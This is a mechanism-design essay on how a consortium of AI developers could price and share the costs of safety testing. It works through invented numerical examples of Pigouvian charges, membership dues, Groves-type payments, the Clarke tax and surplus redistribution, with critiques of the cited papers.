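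The part of this argument about subsidies is sound, but the part about incentives is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which a plant with a tiny share of output pays nearly the full charge on each extra kilogram, however much is refunded. The agency could still be right if managers look at their net bill instead of working out what one more kilogram would cost them. It proposed that the 40% not refunded to plants go to the Swedish treasury. A consortium that wanted to withhold part of its members' refunds would have to find another use for the money.

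### Charges that pay for capacity

One possible use of the revenue is to expand testing capacity. The running example assumes a fixed pool of experts, but over a year or two an operator can train more evaluators or equip another secure facility. Mohring and Harwitz (1962) worked out when revenue from the right road charge exactly pays for the right amount of road capacity.

Suppose members run Q tests a year on K units of capacity. The busier the facility, the longer each test waits. Let x = Q/K be the load and d(x) the cost of delay per test, which the members bear themselves. A unit of capacity costs the operator r per year. The total cost to the group is

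Q × d(x) + rK

One more test raises the load by 1/K. If d′(x) is the rate at which delay cost rises with load, the extra test adds d′(x)/K to the delay cost of each of the Q tests. The total, x × d′(x), is the Pigouvian charge.

One more unit of capacity lowers the load by Q/K² and saves the Q tests x² × d′(x) in delay. It is worth buying as long as the saving is larger than r, so at the best capacity

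x² × d′(x) = r

The operator's revenue is the charge times the number of tests:

Q × x × d′(x) = K × x² × d′(x) = rK

The revenue equals the cost of the capacity whatever the shape of d, as long as delay depends only on the load and every unit of capacity costs the same.

In an example with invented figures, members run 60 tests a year, the delay cost per test is 9Q/K, and capacity costs 4 per unit. The best capacity satisfies 9x² = 4, so x = Q/K = ⅔ and K = 90. The charge is 9 × ⅔ = 6 per test, which raises 360 and exactly covers the cost of 90 units of capacity at 4 each.

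| Capacity | Charge per test | Revenue | Cost of capacity | Total cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 540 | 240 | 780 |
| 90 | 6 | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| 120 | 4.5 | 270 | 480 | 750 |

The other rows, which keep the number of tests at 60, show how an operator could use its accounts to plan capacity. If the charge reflects the actual delays, a surplus means the operator has too little capacity and a deficit means it has too much. The operator would need to know what delay costs members, but would not need to ask them what testing is worth to them.

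Spending each year's revenue on new capacity would be a mistake, though. Verhoef and Mohring, in a discussion paper on misreadings of the 1962 result, show that confusing capital cost with investment cost can lead to large losses. Capital cost is the yearly cost of having the capacity, including interest and wear, while investment cost is what the operator spends on additions that year. A facility that is already the right size still earns its full charge revenue, and that money should repay the original outlay. If the operator spent it all on expansion, the facility would become too large.

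The result also depends on how costs change with scale. Small (1996), in *Economies of Scale and Self-Financing Rules with Noncompetitive Factor Markets*, gives a short general proof. If an operator sells at marginal cost, its revenue is marginal cost times output, while its total cost is average cost times output. So

revenue ÷ cost = marginal cost ÷ average cost

In the running example, the marginal cost at six tests is 12 and the average cost is 6, so charging 12 per test raises twice the total cost. The budget balances when marginal and average cost are equal, and the operator runs a deficit when average cost is higher, as it is with large fixed costs.

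Small argued that highway land becoming more expensive as a road authority buys more of it can alone produce a surplus, even if twice the land and materials would build exactly twice the road. The same may be true of specialist evaluators, since a consortium that wants to hire more virologists with security training probably has to pay all of them more. The surplus could then cover other costs. In the running example, an operator charging 12 per test has a surplus of 36, so it could pay a fixed cost of up to that amount without other funding.

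Small adds the qualification that when a buyer pays more for a scarce input, the sellers gain. If part of the rising cost in the running example is higher pay for experts, that part is a loss to the developers but not to society. A charge that restrains bookings would then benefit the developers partly at the experts' expense, and the overuse would be less wasteful than it looks to them.

### Fixed costs and membership dues

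A testing programme has some costs that don't depend on how many tests it runs. Suppose the programme with 60 tests also needs threat models, a security system and an administrator, at a fixed cost of 120 a year. The best charge is still 6, because an extra test doesn't add to the fixed cost. Revenue is still 360, but total cost is now 480. This fits the general result in *Cost recovery of congested infrastructure under market power* (Verhoef, 2017) that charges cover a share of the capacity cost equal to its elasticity, the percentage by which the cost rises when capacity grows by 1%. Here the elasticity is 0.75, and the revenue of 360 is 75% of the 480 cost.

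The operator could try to close the gap by raising the charge from 6 to 8, but members would then give up tests worth more than their cost. A test costs the group 12, of which 6 is for its own delay and 6 is for the delay to others. At the higher charge, a member would face a total of 14, made up of 6 for the test's own delay and the charge of 8, and would drop a test worth 13.

A two-part tariff avoids this by combining a charge per test with dues, a fixed payment for membership. Three members would each pay dues of 40 and then 6 per test. Since the dues don't depend on how many tests a member runs, they don't affect its bookings once it has joined.

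The dues would have to be higher if members took into account how their bookings delay their own tests. The Mohring-Harwitz result assumes users so small that each ignores the delay it causes to itself. Verhoef points out that the result fails when users have market power, as airlines often do at a congested airport. The members of a small consortium are in the same position. If each of three developers runs 20 of the 60 tests, a developer that adds a test delays its own other tests at a cost of 2, which it takes into account without any charge. The right charge is then 4 instead of 6. Revenue from charges falls to 240, so each developer's dues must double to 80 to cover the total of 480.

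The operator can avoid this with an approach that works like the fixed price of 12 in the running example. It charges 12 per test and compensates members for their delays, which comes to 6 per test. Members then have no reason to hold back tests to shorten their own queues, and the operator's net revenue is 360 again, which brings the dues back to 40. But the operator has to know how much each member loses from a delay, and members would gain by exaggerating their losses.

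The size of the dues in AI testing would depend on the kind of test. For benchmarks, nearly all the cost is fixed. Once experts have written the questions and scoring rules, another run takes mainly computing power, at least until the questions need replacing. Red teaming takes experts' time for every model, so more of its cost varies with use, although the secure environment and the threat model are fixed costs. A threat simulation is expensive each time, but if a consortium ran one a year for all its members, it would be a fixed cost for them.

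The estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* do not separate fixed costs from costs that vary with use. They are for complete engagements, and an auditor's price can include both the hours spent on one client and a share of the auditor's overheads. Some costs that are fixed in the short run vary with use over a longer period. An operator cannot change the size of a secure facility within a month, but it can build a larger or smaller one over several years. Fixed costs seem likely to be a substantial part of a shared programme's costs, because preparation common to all members is a main reason for sharing. If so, a consortium cannot expect charges alone to cover all its costs unless a scarcity of experts raises its marginal cost enough to produce an offsetting surplus.

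Dues can drive away small members. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three developers would gain 35, 55 and 90 a year from the programme, compared with having no access to it, after paying for their tests and bearing the delays. The total of 180 is well above the fixed cost of 120, so the programme is worth running. But with equal dues of 40, the smallest developer stays out. The other two must then pay 60 each, which is more than the 55 the second would gain, so it leaves as well. The third would have to pay 120 for a benefit of 90, so it also leaves and the programme ends.

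The group is worse off if the smallest developer leaves, because that developer's charges pay for the capacity it uses and any dues it pays help the others. Dues of 20, 40 and 60 would keep all three developers. To set them, the operator would need a measure of size that members won't change just to lower their dues. Revenue might work, but the number of tests booked would not, because the dues would then turn back into a charge per test.

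A fixed cost per participant can exclude small users even when the charge is refunded, as it did in the Swedish scheme. Monitoring cost each plant SEK 140,000 to 193,000 a year. For a plant that produced 25 gigawatt hours at the average emission rate of 1992, this would have been between a third and a half of its charge. Sweden brought such plants in only after monitoring became cheaper. A consortium would face a similar problem if every member had to pay for its own secure connection to the testing facility, whatever its dues.

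The operator could also let members choose between two tariffs, for example a charge of 9 per test with no dues, or a charge of 6 per test with dues of 45. Suppose the smallest developer in the last example runs 10 tests and the other two run 25 each. The smallest would choose the first tariff, where it pays at most 30 extra, less than the 35 it gains from the programme. The larger two would choose the second, since the higher charge would cost each of them an extra 75 for the same number of tests, more than the dues of 45. If nobody changed its bookings, the operator would collect 30 + 45 + 45 = 120 and cover its fixed cost. The smallest developer would actually run slightly fewer tests at the higher charge, so the dues would have to be slightly above 45, but the operator would keep all three members without asking any of them what testing was worth.

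## Incentive payments when members' needs are private: surplus, deficit and exact balance

### A payment based on bookings alone

To set the fixed price at 12, the operator had to know that six tests were best for the group, and members had reasons to mislead it. A Groves-type payment avoids this problem by making each member's gain change one for one with the group's total gain. A member pursuing its own gain then books what is best for the group, and the operator doesn't have to ask what a test is worth.

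Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, trace this kind of payment to William Vickrey, who proposed the first one in 1961. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves rediscovered it independently about a decade later. Groves wanted to reward the divisional managers of a large firm so that they would act as a team. In these early schemes, people report how much they value each option, whereas Barreto and colleagues base the payment on how much electricity each customer uses, which the utility measures anyway.

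The operator bills every test at average cost, as before, and then gives each member a transfer:

Iᵢ = Q₋ᵢ × (h(Q₋ᵢ) − p(Q))

Here Q₋ᵢ is the number of tests the other members run, and p(Q) is the average price, which equals Q in the running example. The operator calculates the baseline price h(Q₋ᵢ) from the others' tests. A positive transfer lowers the member's bill, and a negative one raises it.

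Without the transfer, developer i's net benefit is the value of its tests minus qᵢQ. The transfer subtracts another Q₋ᵢQ and adds Q₋ᵢh(Q₋ᵢ). Since qᵢ and Q₋ᵢ add up to Q, the result is

value − Q² + Q₋ᵢh(Q₋ᵢ)

Developer i now bears the whole cost of the programme, Q², and receives an amount that its own bookings cannot change. It books until

aᵢ − qᵢ = 2Q

which is the condition for the best plan, so the developers run 1, 2 and 3 tests. The choice of h has no effect on bookings. It only determines how much money changes hands.

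The best plan is a Nash equilibrium here, but booking the right number is not a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do). Developer 1's best number of tests, (13 − 2Q₋₁)/3, depends on what the others book, so members may need several rounds to find the equilibrium. Suppose they start from the 8.4 tests of average-cost pricing. If all three respond simultaneously to the previous round's total, they overshoot, and the total falls to 2.8 and then rises to 10.3. If they revise their bookings one at a time, the total is 5.9 after one round, and the bookings then move steadily towards 1, 2 and 3. When a member gains from revising its booking, the group gains the same amount, so these revisions never leave the group worse off. An operator could therefore let members revise their bookings in a fixed order before each testing period.

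### Two baselines, with a surplus and a deficit

Barreto and colleagues propose two baseline prices. One, the zero baseline, is the price the others would have paid if developer i had run no tests, so h = p. Without Developer 1, the other two would have paid 5 per test for their five tests. They pay 6 with Developer 1 in the programme, so Developer 1 owes an extra 1 on each of those tests, or 5 in all. Its total payment is 6 + 5 = 11, which equals the cost its testing adds to the programme (36 − 25).

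Under the average baseline, the operator instead assumes that developer i ran as many tests as the others did on average. The operator calculates the baseline price by multiplying the others' total by N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three members. The others run five tests, so the baseline price for Developer 1 is 7.5. The actual price is 6, so Developer 1 receives the difference of 1.5 for each of the others' five tests.

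| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average-cost bill | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Zero baseline: transfer | −5 | −8 | −9 | −22 |
| Zero baseline: payment | 11 | 20 | 27 | 58 |
| Zero baseline: net benefit | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 21 |
| Average baseline: transfer | 7.5 | 0 | −4.5 | 3 |
| Average baseline: payment | −1.5 | 12 | 22.5 | 33 |
| Average baseline: net benefit | 14 | 14 | 18 | 46 |

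Under the zero baseline, members pay 58 for testing that costs 36, so the operator has a surplus of 22. Members pay the same amounts as under the Pigouvian charges of 5, 4 and 3, but the operator no longer has to know the best plan to calculate them. As with those charges, every member would prefer plain average-cost pricing unless the operator returned most of the surplus.

But returning the surplus brings back some of the overuse. An equal refund weakens the charge, as before, and each member also receives a third of the extra charges that its bookings cause the others to pay. The three then run 7.4 tests, and their joint net benefit is 40.5 instead of 43. Groves and Ledyard point out that no fixed rule can return the surplus in a way unrelated to anyone's behaviour, which Clarke had assumed was possible for his version. One solution is to give the money to a member whose needs the operator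 ignores. Nath and Sandholm (2018), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, show that when values can take any form, a fixed rule that balances the budget and makes honest reporting safe must ignore some member's needs.

A surplus is more useful if the consortium has fixed costs. Suppose the programme also needs a secure environment costing 22. If members paid for it with equal dues on top of average-cost pricing, their net benefits would be about 0.6, 4.4 and 9.0. Under the zero baseline, the surplus would pay for it, leaving them with 1.5, 6 and 13.5. The surplus covers the cost exactly only because this invented example sets the two equal. In practice the surplus would vary with bookings, while the fixed cost would not.

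The average baseline has the opposite problem, because members pay only 33 and the operator has a deficit of 3. For this cost function, the deficit is

N/(N − 1) × the sum of (qᵢ − average)²

In the example, the squared differences from the average of two tests are 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2, so the deficit is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If all members run the same number of tests, the deficit is zero. In the simulations by Barreto and colleagues, the imbalance never exceeded 0.1, but the customers were nearly identical. If one of three members ran all six tests, it would pay the full cost of 36 and the other two would receive 18 each, leaving the operator no money for the testing.

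When members are alike, fixed dues could cover the deficit. Dues of 1 each would leave the three developers with 13, 13 and 17, all better off than under average-cost pricing. But the operator would have to set the dues before it saw the bookings. If it collected a third of the actual deficit from each member afterwards, the dues would depend on bookings and change members' incentives.

An operator could also choose a baseline between the two. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, look for the Groves-type rules that leave members best off without ever running a deficit. In the running example, if the operator knew that no member would run more than half the tests, it could multiply the others' total by 4/3 instead of 1.5 and never lose money. At the best plan it would have a surplus of 5.3, and Developer 2 would be slightly worse off than under average-cost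 pricing.

### Reversed labels in the 2019 paper

In their 2019 paper, Barreto and colleagues say the zero baseline produces a deficit and the average baseline produces a surplus. Their formula for a customer's net benefit implies the reverse. They define the payment as the average-cost bill plus Iᵢ, but calculate the net benefit as if the utility had subtracted Iᵢ from the bill.

Only subtracting Iᵢ from the bill gives the right incentive. If the operator added it instead, developer i would book until aᵢ − qᵢ = 2qᵢ. The three would run 14 tests, which would be worth about 164 to them and cost 196. The simulations in the same paper also support subtraction. Customers earn less under the version labelled a deficit, but they would earn more if outside money covered part of their costs.

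Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano (2014) have the signs right in an earlier version of the work, *Incentives-Based Mechanism for Efficient Demand Response Programs*. They subtract Iᵢ from the bill and conclude that the average baseline needs an outside subsidy. They also prove that, compared with paying the average price for the same consumption, users who consume less than the average gain from the transfers and heavier users do not. In the running example, the average baseline likewise raises Developer 1's net benefit at the best plan from 6.5 to 14, leaves Developer 2's at 14 and lowers Developer 3's from 22.5 to 18. They leave open the harder comparison, with what users would actually do under average-cost pricing. By that comparison, all three developers in the running example gain.

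Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper proves that no choice of h can achieve budget balance, whichever sign the transfers have, although the paper's abstract claims a version that does.

### Why the others' total is not enough

The proof compares two patterns of bookings. The budget balances only if the transfers add up to zero. Because the operator does not know members' needs in advance, the transfers must add up to zero for every pattern that might occur.

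Suppose first that one of three developers runs all the tests. Its transfer is zero, because the others run none. For each of the other two, the others' tests make up the full total. If that total is four, each receives 4 × (h(4) − 4), and the transfers add up to zero only if h(4) = 4.

Now suppose that each developer runs two tests. The average price is 6, and for each developer, the others again run four tests in total. Each receives 4 × (h(4) − 6), so the budget balances only if h(4) = 6. The previous case required a different value of h(4), so no function h balances the budget in both cases. The same contradiction arises for any number of members and any average cost that rises with use.

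The problem is that Developer 1's transfer depends only on the others' total, not on how they divide it. The transfer is the same whether the other two run two tests each or one of them runs all four, although the charges in these two cases are very different.

Abandoning Groves-type payments would not help. If any pattern of bookings might be the best one, a member must face the group's marginal cost, 2Q, at every pattern. Its payment must then be Q² minus a term that does not depend on its own bookings, which is the Groves form. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proves a similar uniqueness result for schemes in which people report their values. The operator's only remaining choice is what to use in calculating the term that does not depend on the member's own bookings.

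### Exact balance with three or more members

The budget can balance if the operator uses each member's bookings separately. For three members and the quadratic cost of the running example, Developer 1's transfer is

I₁ = 2q₂q₃ − q₁(q₂ + q₃)

and the other two transfers have the same form. The subtracted part is the charge from the zero baseline, which adds up to 22 across the three members. To see where the rest comes from, divide those charges by pairs. Developers 2 and 3 raise the price of each other's tests, and each pays 2 × 3 = 6 for doing so. The operator gives these 12 to Developer 1, which is not part of the pair. It gives the 6 that Developers 1 and 3 pay on each other's account to Developer 2, and the 4 from Developers 1 and 2 to Developer 3.

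| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for raising others' price | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Refund from the other two's charges | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Transfer | 7 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Payment | −1 | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| Net benefit | 13.5 | 12 | 17.5 | 43 |

This pairwise rule returns all the money without weakening the charge's incentive effect, because no member can change its own refund. The developers run 1, 2 and 3 tests, and all three are better off than under average-cost pricing, though Developer 2 gains only 0.24. With more than three members, the operator divides each pair's charges equally among everyone outside the pair.

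Economists have known since the 1970s that quadratic functions make exact balance possible. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, applied Groves-type payments to inputs that several producers share. Groves and Ledyard then designed a scheme for public goods in which each person sends a single number, the amount to add to what the others have requested. A person's tax rises with the distance between their number and the others' average, and falls as the others' numbers differ more among themselves. With three or more people, the taxes always add up to the cost. Healy and Jain (2017), in *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms*, explain that the scheme balances because it treats everyone's preferences as quadratic, and Groves-type payments balance in that case.

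Two members cannot use the pairwise rule, since nobody is outside the pair, and no other refund would work either. The operator would have to return 2q₁q₂ in total, with Developer 1's refund depending only on q₂ and Developer 2's only on q₁. If Developer 1 runs no tests, the refunds must add up to zero whatever Developer 2 does, so Developer 1's refund cannot vary with q₂. Likewise, Developer 2's refund cannot vary with q₁. The total refund would then be constant, even though 2q₁q₂ varies. Two developers that share a testing programme must therefore accept a surplus, a deficit or some misuse, unless they know each other's needs.

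Budget balance also depends on the shape of the cost function. If the cost contained a term in Q³, some charges would depend on the bookings of three members at once, and a consortium of three would have no other member to receive them. With four members, the budget could balance. An operator can estimate its own cost curve much more easily than its members' needs, so it could check how closely a quadratic fits. If the fit is close, the remaining imbalance is small and a modest reserve could absorb it.

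Another approach is to ask members for more information. *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2013) balances the budget of a data network by having users exchange one extra signal. This method does not require a quadratic cost, but it guarantees balance only at the Nash equilibrium. The pairwise rule balances the budget for any bookings, so the operator does not lose money while members are still adjusting theirs.

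Exact balance also reduces members' privacy. Developer 1 can work out from the price of 6 and its own single test that the other two run five tests between them. It can then infer from its transfer of 7 that q₂q₃ = 6, so one rival runs two tests and the other three. It does not know which is which, but it could probably guess. Under either baseline, it could learn no more than the rivals' total from its bill. Developers may care about this loss of privacy because a burst of testing often precedes a launch.

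The pairwise rule also does not guarantee that everyone prefers it to average-cost pricing. Suppose a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 12.5, 14 and 15.5, a slightly wider spread than in the running example. The best plan is now 0.5, 2 and 3.5 tests. Developer 2 has a net benefit of 9.5 under the pairwise rule, compared with 11.76 under average-cost pricing, although its own needs have not changed. It does worse under the pairwise rule because Developer 1 now runs so few tests that the charges between Developers 1 and 3, which fund Developer 2's refund, have shrunk. Groves and Ledyard describe a more extreme danger in their own scheme. If everyone except one person has the same tastes and wants to spend nearly all their income on public goods, their requests could unintentionally bankrupt that one person.

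### Idle members, collusion and misreported use

The most serious weakness of the pairwise rule is that it pays members that do no testing. Suppose Developer 1 has no model to test this year. The other two run 2.4 and 3.4 tests, which cost 33.64, and Developer 1 collects 2 × 2.4 × 3.4, or about 16.3. Developers 2 and 3 pay for this as well as their own testing, so their net benefits are 8.6 and 17.3. If they left and shared the cost of their tests at the average price, their net benefits would be 17.1 and 22.5.

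An operator that treats its members alike cannot avoid this. Let S(x, y) be the refund to a member when the other two run x and y tests. The refunds must add up to 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃).

- If nobody runs tests, the refunds must add up to zero, so S(0, 0) = 0.
- If one member runs x tests, they must again add up to zero. The other two members each receive S(x, 0), so this is also zero.
- If two members run x and y tests, the refunds must add up to 2xy. The two active members receive nothing, so the idle one gets it all.

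The problem shrinks as membership grows. If the active members all run the same number of tests, a single idle member collects 1/(N − 1) of the testing cost, which is half in a consortium of three and a fifth in a consortium of six. The operator could refuse to pay idle members, but the money would then become a surplus, and a member with very little to test would still receive almost as much.

A developer can exploit the same weakness by enrolling sham members. Suppose Developer 3 enrols a subsidiary that runs no tests. The bookings stay at 1, 2 and 3, but there are now four members, and the subsidiary collects 11. Developer 3's own transfer falls from −5 to −7, so it gains 9 overall, 6 from Developer 1 and 3 from Developer 2. The refund makes the sham profitable, as equal refunds did. Under the zero baseline, an idle subsidiary would receive nothing, and splitting real bookings between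 two subsidiaries would raise the combined bill.

Two real members can gain by doing the opposite and booking under one name. If Developer 3 books five tests and passes two of them to Developer 2, the operator sees Developer 2 as idle. Together they pay 25 instead of 37, while Developer 1, which has changed nothing, pays 11 instead of receiving 1. This is harder to do with safety testing, because testers work on a particular model and usually know whose it is. It is easier if the two companies build on the same underlying model or jointly own the company that develops it.

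All Groves-type payments based on use also depend on accurate records of that use. Barreto and colleagues assume that customers cannot tamper with their meters, and add that the utility can check total demand against the electricity it generates. The operator of a testing programme could similarly compare bookings with its experts' invoices. This would catch an error in the total, but it would miss tests recorded under the wrong member's name, and those errors matter a great deal under the pairwise rule.

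Tests are also less uniform than kilowatt hours. A member could describe a month of expert red teaming as a single test, so the operator would do better to count expert hours. That count would still miss the hours of experts whom a member hired directly. The member would pay no charge for those hours, even though they would leave less of the experts' time for everyone else. Members might have to agree to hire certain specialists only through the consortium.

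### The schemes compared

The table uses the running example throughout, with net benefits after refunds and transfers.

| Scheme | Tests | Members' joint net benefit | Operator's balance | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost pricing | 8.4 | 36.0 | 0 | Costs and bookings |
| Serial cost sharing | 6.3 | 42.4 | 0 | Costs and bookings |
| Charges of 5, 4 and 3, no refund | 6 | 21 | Surplus of 22 | The best plan |
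| Flat charge of 6, equal refunds | 6 | 42.75 | 0 | The best total |
| Fixed price of 12, equal refunds | 6 | 43 | 0 | The best total |
| Groves-type payment, zero baseline | 6 | 21 | Surplus of 22 | Costs and bookings |
| Zero baseline, surplus divided equally | 7.4 | 40.5 | 0 | Costs and bookings |
| Groves-type payment, average baseline | 6 | 46 | Deficit of 3 | Costs and bookings |
| Groves-type payment, pairwise rule | 6 | 43 | 0 | Costs and bookings |

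The joint net benefit of 46 includes the 3 that somebody else has to pay. Serial cost sharing uses the same records and comes within 2% of the pairwise rule, and an idle member pays and receives nothing. A consortium of similar developers may well decide that the last 2% is not worth the risk of sham members.

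## Why truthfulness, efficiency, balance and free choice conflict

### One facility and two payment rules

A consortium can adjust how many tests it runs, but some decisions are all or nothing. Suppose the three developers are considering a test facility that costs 30 and that all of them could use. It is worth 5 to Developer 1, 12 to Developer 2 and 20 to Developer 3. The total value is 37, so building it gives the group a net benefit of 7. Only the developers know these values, so the operator has to ask for them.

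Ideally, every member would do best by answering honestly, and the operator would build the facility exactly when it is worth more than it costs. Payments would add up to 30, and no member would be worse off than without the facility. Two well-known payment rules achieve the first two aims, but neither balances the budget, and one also leaves a member worse off.

One rule charges each developer an equal cost share of 10, leaving net values of −5, 2 and 10. It then adds the Clarke tax, which a developer pays only if its report changes the decision. The tax equals the net loss this change causes the others. Without Developer 3, the other two would have a combined net value of −3 and reject the facility. Developer 3's report reverses that decision, so it pays 3 on top of its share. It cannot reduce the tax by understating its value, because the tax depends only on the others' reports.

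The operator cannot simply return this tax of 3. If it divided the tax equally, Developer 1 would receive 1. But if Developer 1 reported a value of 0 instead of 5, the operator would still build the facility, Developer 3's tax would rise to 8, and Developer 1's refund would rise to 2.67. If Developer 2 then understated its value by more than 2, the reported total would fall below 30 and the group would lose a worthwhile facility.

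The other rule has no fixed shares. Each member pays 30 minus the sum of the others' values, or nothing if that amount is negative. This is the lowest value the member could report and still get the facility, so the rule can be called the threshold rule.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 12 | 20 | 37 |
| Equal shares plus Clarke tax: payment | 10 | 10 | 13 | 33 |
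| Equal shares plus Clarke tax: net benefit | −5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Threshold rule: payment | 0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Threshold rule: net benefit | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

Under equal shares plus the Clarke tax, the operator has a surplus of 3, and Developer 1 loses 5 compared with having no facility. Under the threshold rule, no developer loses, but the operator has a deficit of 12.

Economists use Clarke's name for both rules, which causes some confusion. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes the Clarke mechanism as running no deficit, while *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) describes it as running a deficit. Pram and Schipper also say the mechanism is well known to satisfy participation constraints, but Developer 1's loss shows that the version with equal cost shares does not.

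### No exact balance if honesty is a dominant strategy

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves-type payments both make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to the efficient decision. They assumed that members could have any preferences. Holmstrom extended the result to any narrower set of preferences that is smoothly connected, which means roughly that it has no gaps.

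The facility example illustrates the proof. Once the others have reported, a member's payment can take only two values, one if the operator builds and one if it does not, because a member who could get the same decision at different prices would choose the report with the lowest price. The difference between the two payments must equal a threshold, 30 minus the others' total value. If the difference were smaller, a member whose value was just below the threshold would exaggerate to get the facility, and if it were larger, a member whose value was just above the threshold would understate that value to prevent construction. The operator can choose only an amount, added to both payments, that does not depend on the member's own report.

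These additional amounts cannot balance the budget. Under a Groves-type payment, each member gains the group's whole net benefit minus that member's additional amount. Before those amounts are subtracted, three members would together gain three times the net benefit, so balancing the budget would require the amounts to total exactly twice the net benefit in every case.

If each of the three developers values the facility at either 0 or 12, there are eight cases. The facility is worth building only if all three value it at 12, and the net benefit is then 6. The additional amounts must therefore add up to 12 in that case and to zero in the other seven. The eight totals can be combined into one sum, with a plus sign for each case in which an odd number of developers have a value of 12 and a minus sign for the others. Developer 1's amount does not depend on its own report, so it is the same in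 any two cases that differ only in Developer 1's value. Those two cases have opposite signs, so the amounts cancel. The same happens for the other two developers, so the sum must be zero, but the required totals make it 12.

A quadratic net benefit passes this test with three members, so exact balance was possible for test bookings. For smooth problems in general, *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) turned the question of whether a suitable rule exists into whether a set of differential equations has a solution.

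This result holds even for a consortium of three to six developers. But the consortium may not need honesty to be a dominant strategy. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, point out that Nash equilibrium is a much weaker requirement, and that Groves and Ledyard met it for public goods without losing efficiency. Developers who know each other's values well could reasonably rely on Nash equilibrium.

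Gaps between possible values can also help. Suppose everyone knows that the facility is worth 0 or 5 to Developer 1, 0 or 12 to Developer 2 and 0 or 20 to Developer 3. It is worth building exactly when Developers 2 and 3 both have the higher value. The operator could offer to build it if Developer 2 agrees to pay 11 and Developer 3 agrees to pay 19. Each would accept only if its value were high, the payments would cover the cost, and nobody would lose. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) studies such gaps more generally and shows that the standard efficient rule does not always raise as much money as possible. However, real values are unlikely to have such convenient gaps.

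### How much of a surplus the operator can return

Since the operator cannot return the whole surplus, economists have looked for ways to return part of it. Guo and colleagues describe a method that Ruggiero Cavallo published in 2006. For each member, the operator calculates the smallest surplus that any report from that member could have produced, given the others' reports. It divides this amount by the number of members and pays the member the result. No member can change its own refund, and the refunds never add up to more than the actual surplus.

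The method works well for auctions. Suppose four developers bid 10, 8, 6 and 4 for a week with the only available team of virologists, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, 8. For each developer, the smallest possible surplus is the second-highest bid among the other three, which is 6 for the two highest bidders and 8 for the other two. Each developer gets a quarter of that amount back, so the refunds are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2, and the operator returns 7 of the 8 it collected. In the worst case, only two developers bid more than zero, and the operator returns a third of the surplus if the group has three members and two-thirds if it has six. Guo and Conitzer, and separately Moulin, published rules in 2009 that return as much as possible in the worst case when a group auctions several identical items.

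Cavallo's refund is zero for the facility. Whatever any two developers report, the third could have made a report under which nobody would owe tax, so the smallest possible surplus is always zero. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, prove that the refund is zero for any yes-or-no project with equal cost shares. They also prove that no other efficient, deficit-free rule with a dominant strategy would leave the members' joint net benefit at least as high in every case and higher in some. With unequal cost shares, some improvement is possible.

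An operator can still choose a rule that returns more in some cases and less in others. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) uses small neural networks to search for rules that maximize the share of total value members keep in the worst case. That share is two-thirds with three or four members and five-sevenths with five, and no rule can do better. With six members, the best rule found guarantees about 71%, while the theoretical limit is about 87%.

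These guarantees are less useful than they sound, because the total value includes the 30 that members save if they do not build. With a total value of 37, a two-thirds guarantee would let the operator keep up to 12.3, more than the facility's entire net benefit. In this example, the operator keeps 1.67 under Guo's three-member rule, compared with 3 under the Clarke tax. But if all three developers valued the facility at 30, the operator would keep 30 under Guo's rule and nothing under the Clarke tax.

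*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, October 2026) settled a question open since 2012 by proving that the guaranteed share can approach 100% as a group grows, whatever values its members have. Under the proposed rule, the operator estimates each missing report from the other members' reports. It then estimates the error in that estimate, the error in the second estimate, and so on. A small surcharge prevents a deficit. An AI system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, found the construction and a first proof, which Guo then rewrote.

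This result does not help a small consortium, because the paper's formula gives a guarantee above zero only for groups of more than about 10,000 members. The rule also does not ensure voluntary participation, so a member like Developer 1 could still be worse off than if there were no facility.

### Who can keep the money

Any surplus the operator cannot safely return has to go to someone outside the consortium. Bengt Holmström reached a similar conclusion in a 1982 paper on teams in which nobody can tell how much each member contributed. If the members always divide everything they produce among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to contribute the efficient amount.

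Suppose each developer promises to lend the facility an experienced tester for a year. An experienced tester costs the developer 5 and raises the value of the facility's results by 9, or 3 for each member. A weak tester costs nothing and adds nothing. The operator can judge the results as a whole but not the individual testers. Without a penalty, each developer would send a weak tester, because it would save 5 and lose only 3.

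To prevent this, a developer that sends a weak tester must lose at least 5. The operator does not know which developer is responsible, so all three must lose at least 5, or 15 in total. One weak tester lowers the value of the results by only 9, so the group must lose at least 6 more. The operator could take a deposit of 3 from each member and give all the deposits to a charity if the results fall short. If it divided the deposits equally among the members instead, each would get its 3 back and there would be no penalty.

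This problem can affect a group of any size, but developers whose staff work side by side would often know which of them had sent a weak tester. The operator could then fine only that developer and divide the money among the others.

A consortium that takes no outside subsidy may therefore still need an outside recipient. The recipient should have no say in the testing, because it gains when the group fails. It should not spend the money on anything members would otherwise have bought. For example, if a research institute received the money and then ran the members' planned tests for free, the donation would in effect be a refund.

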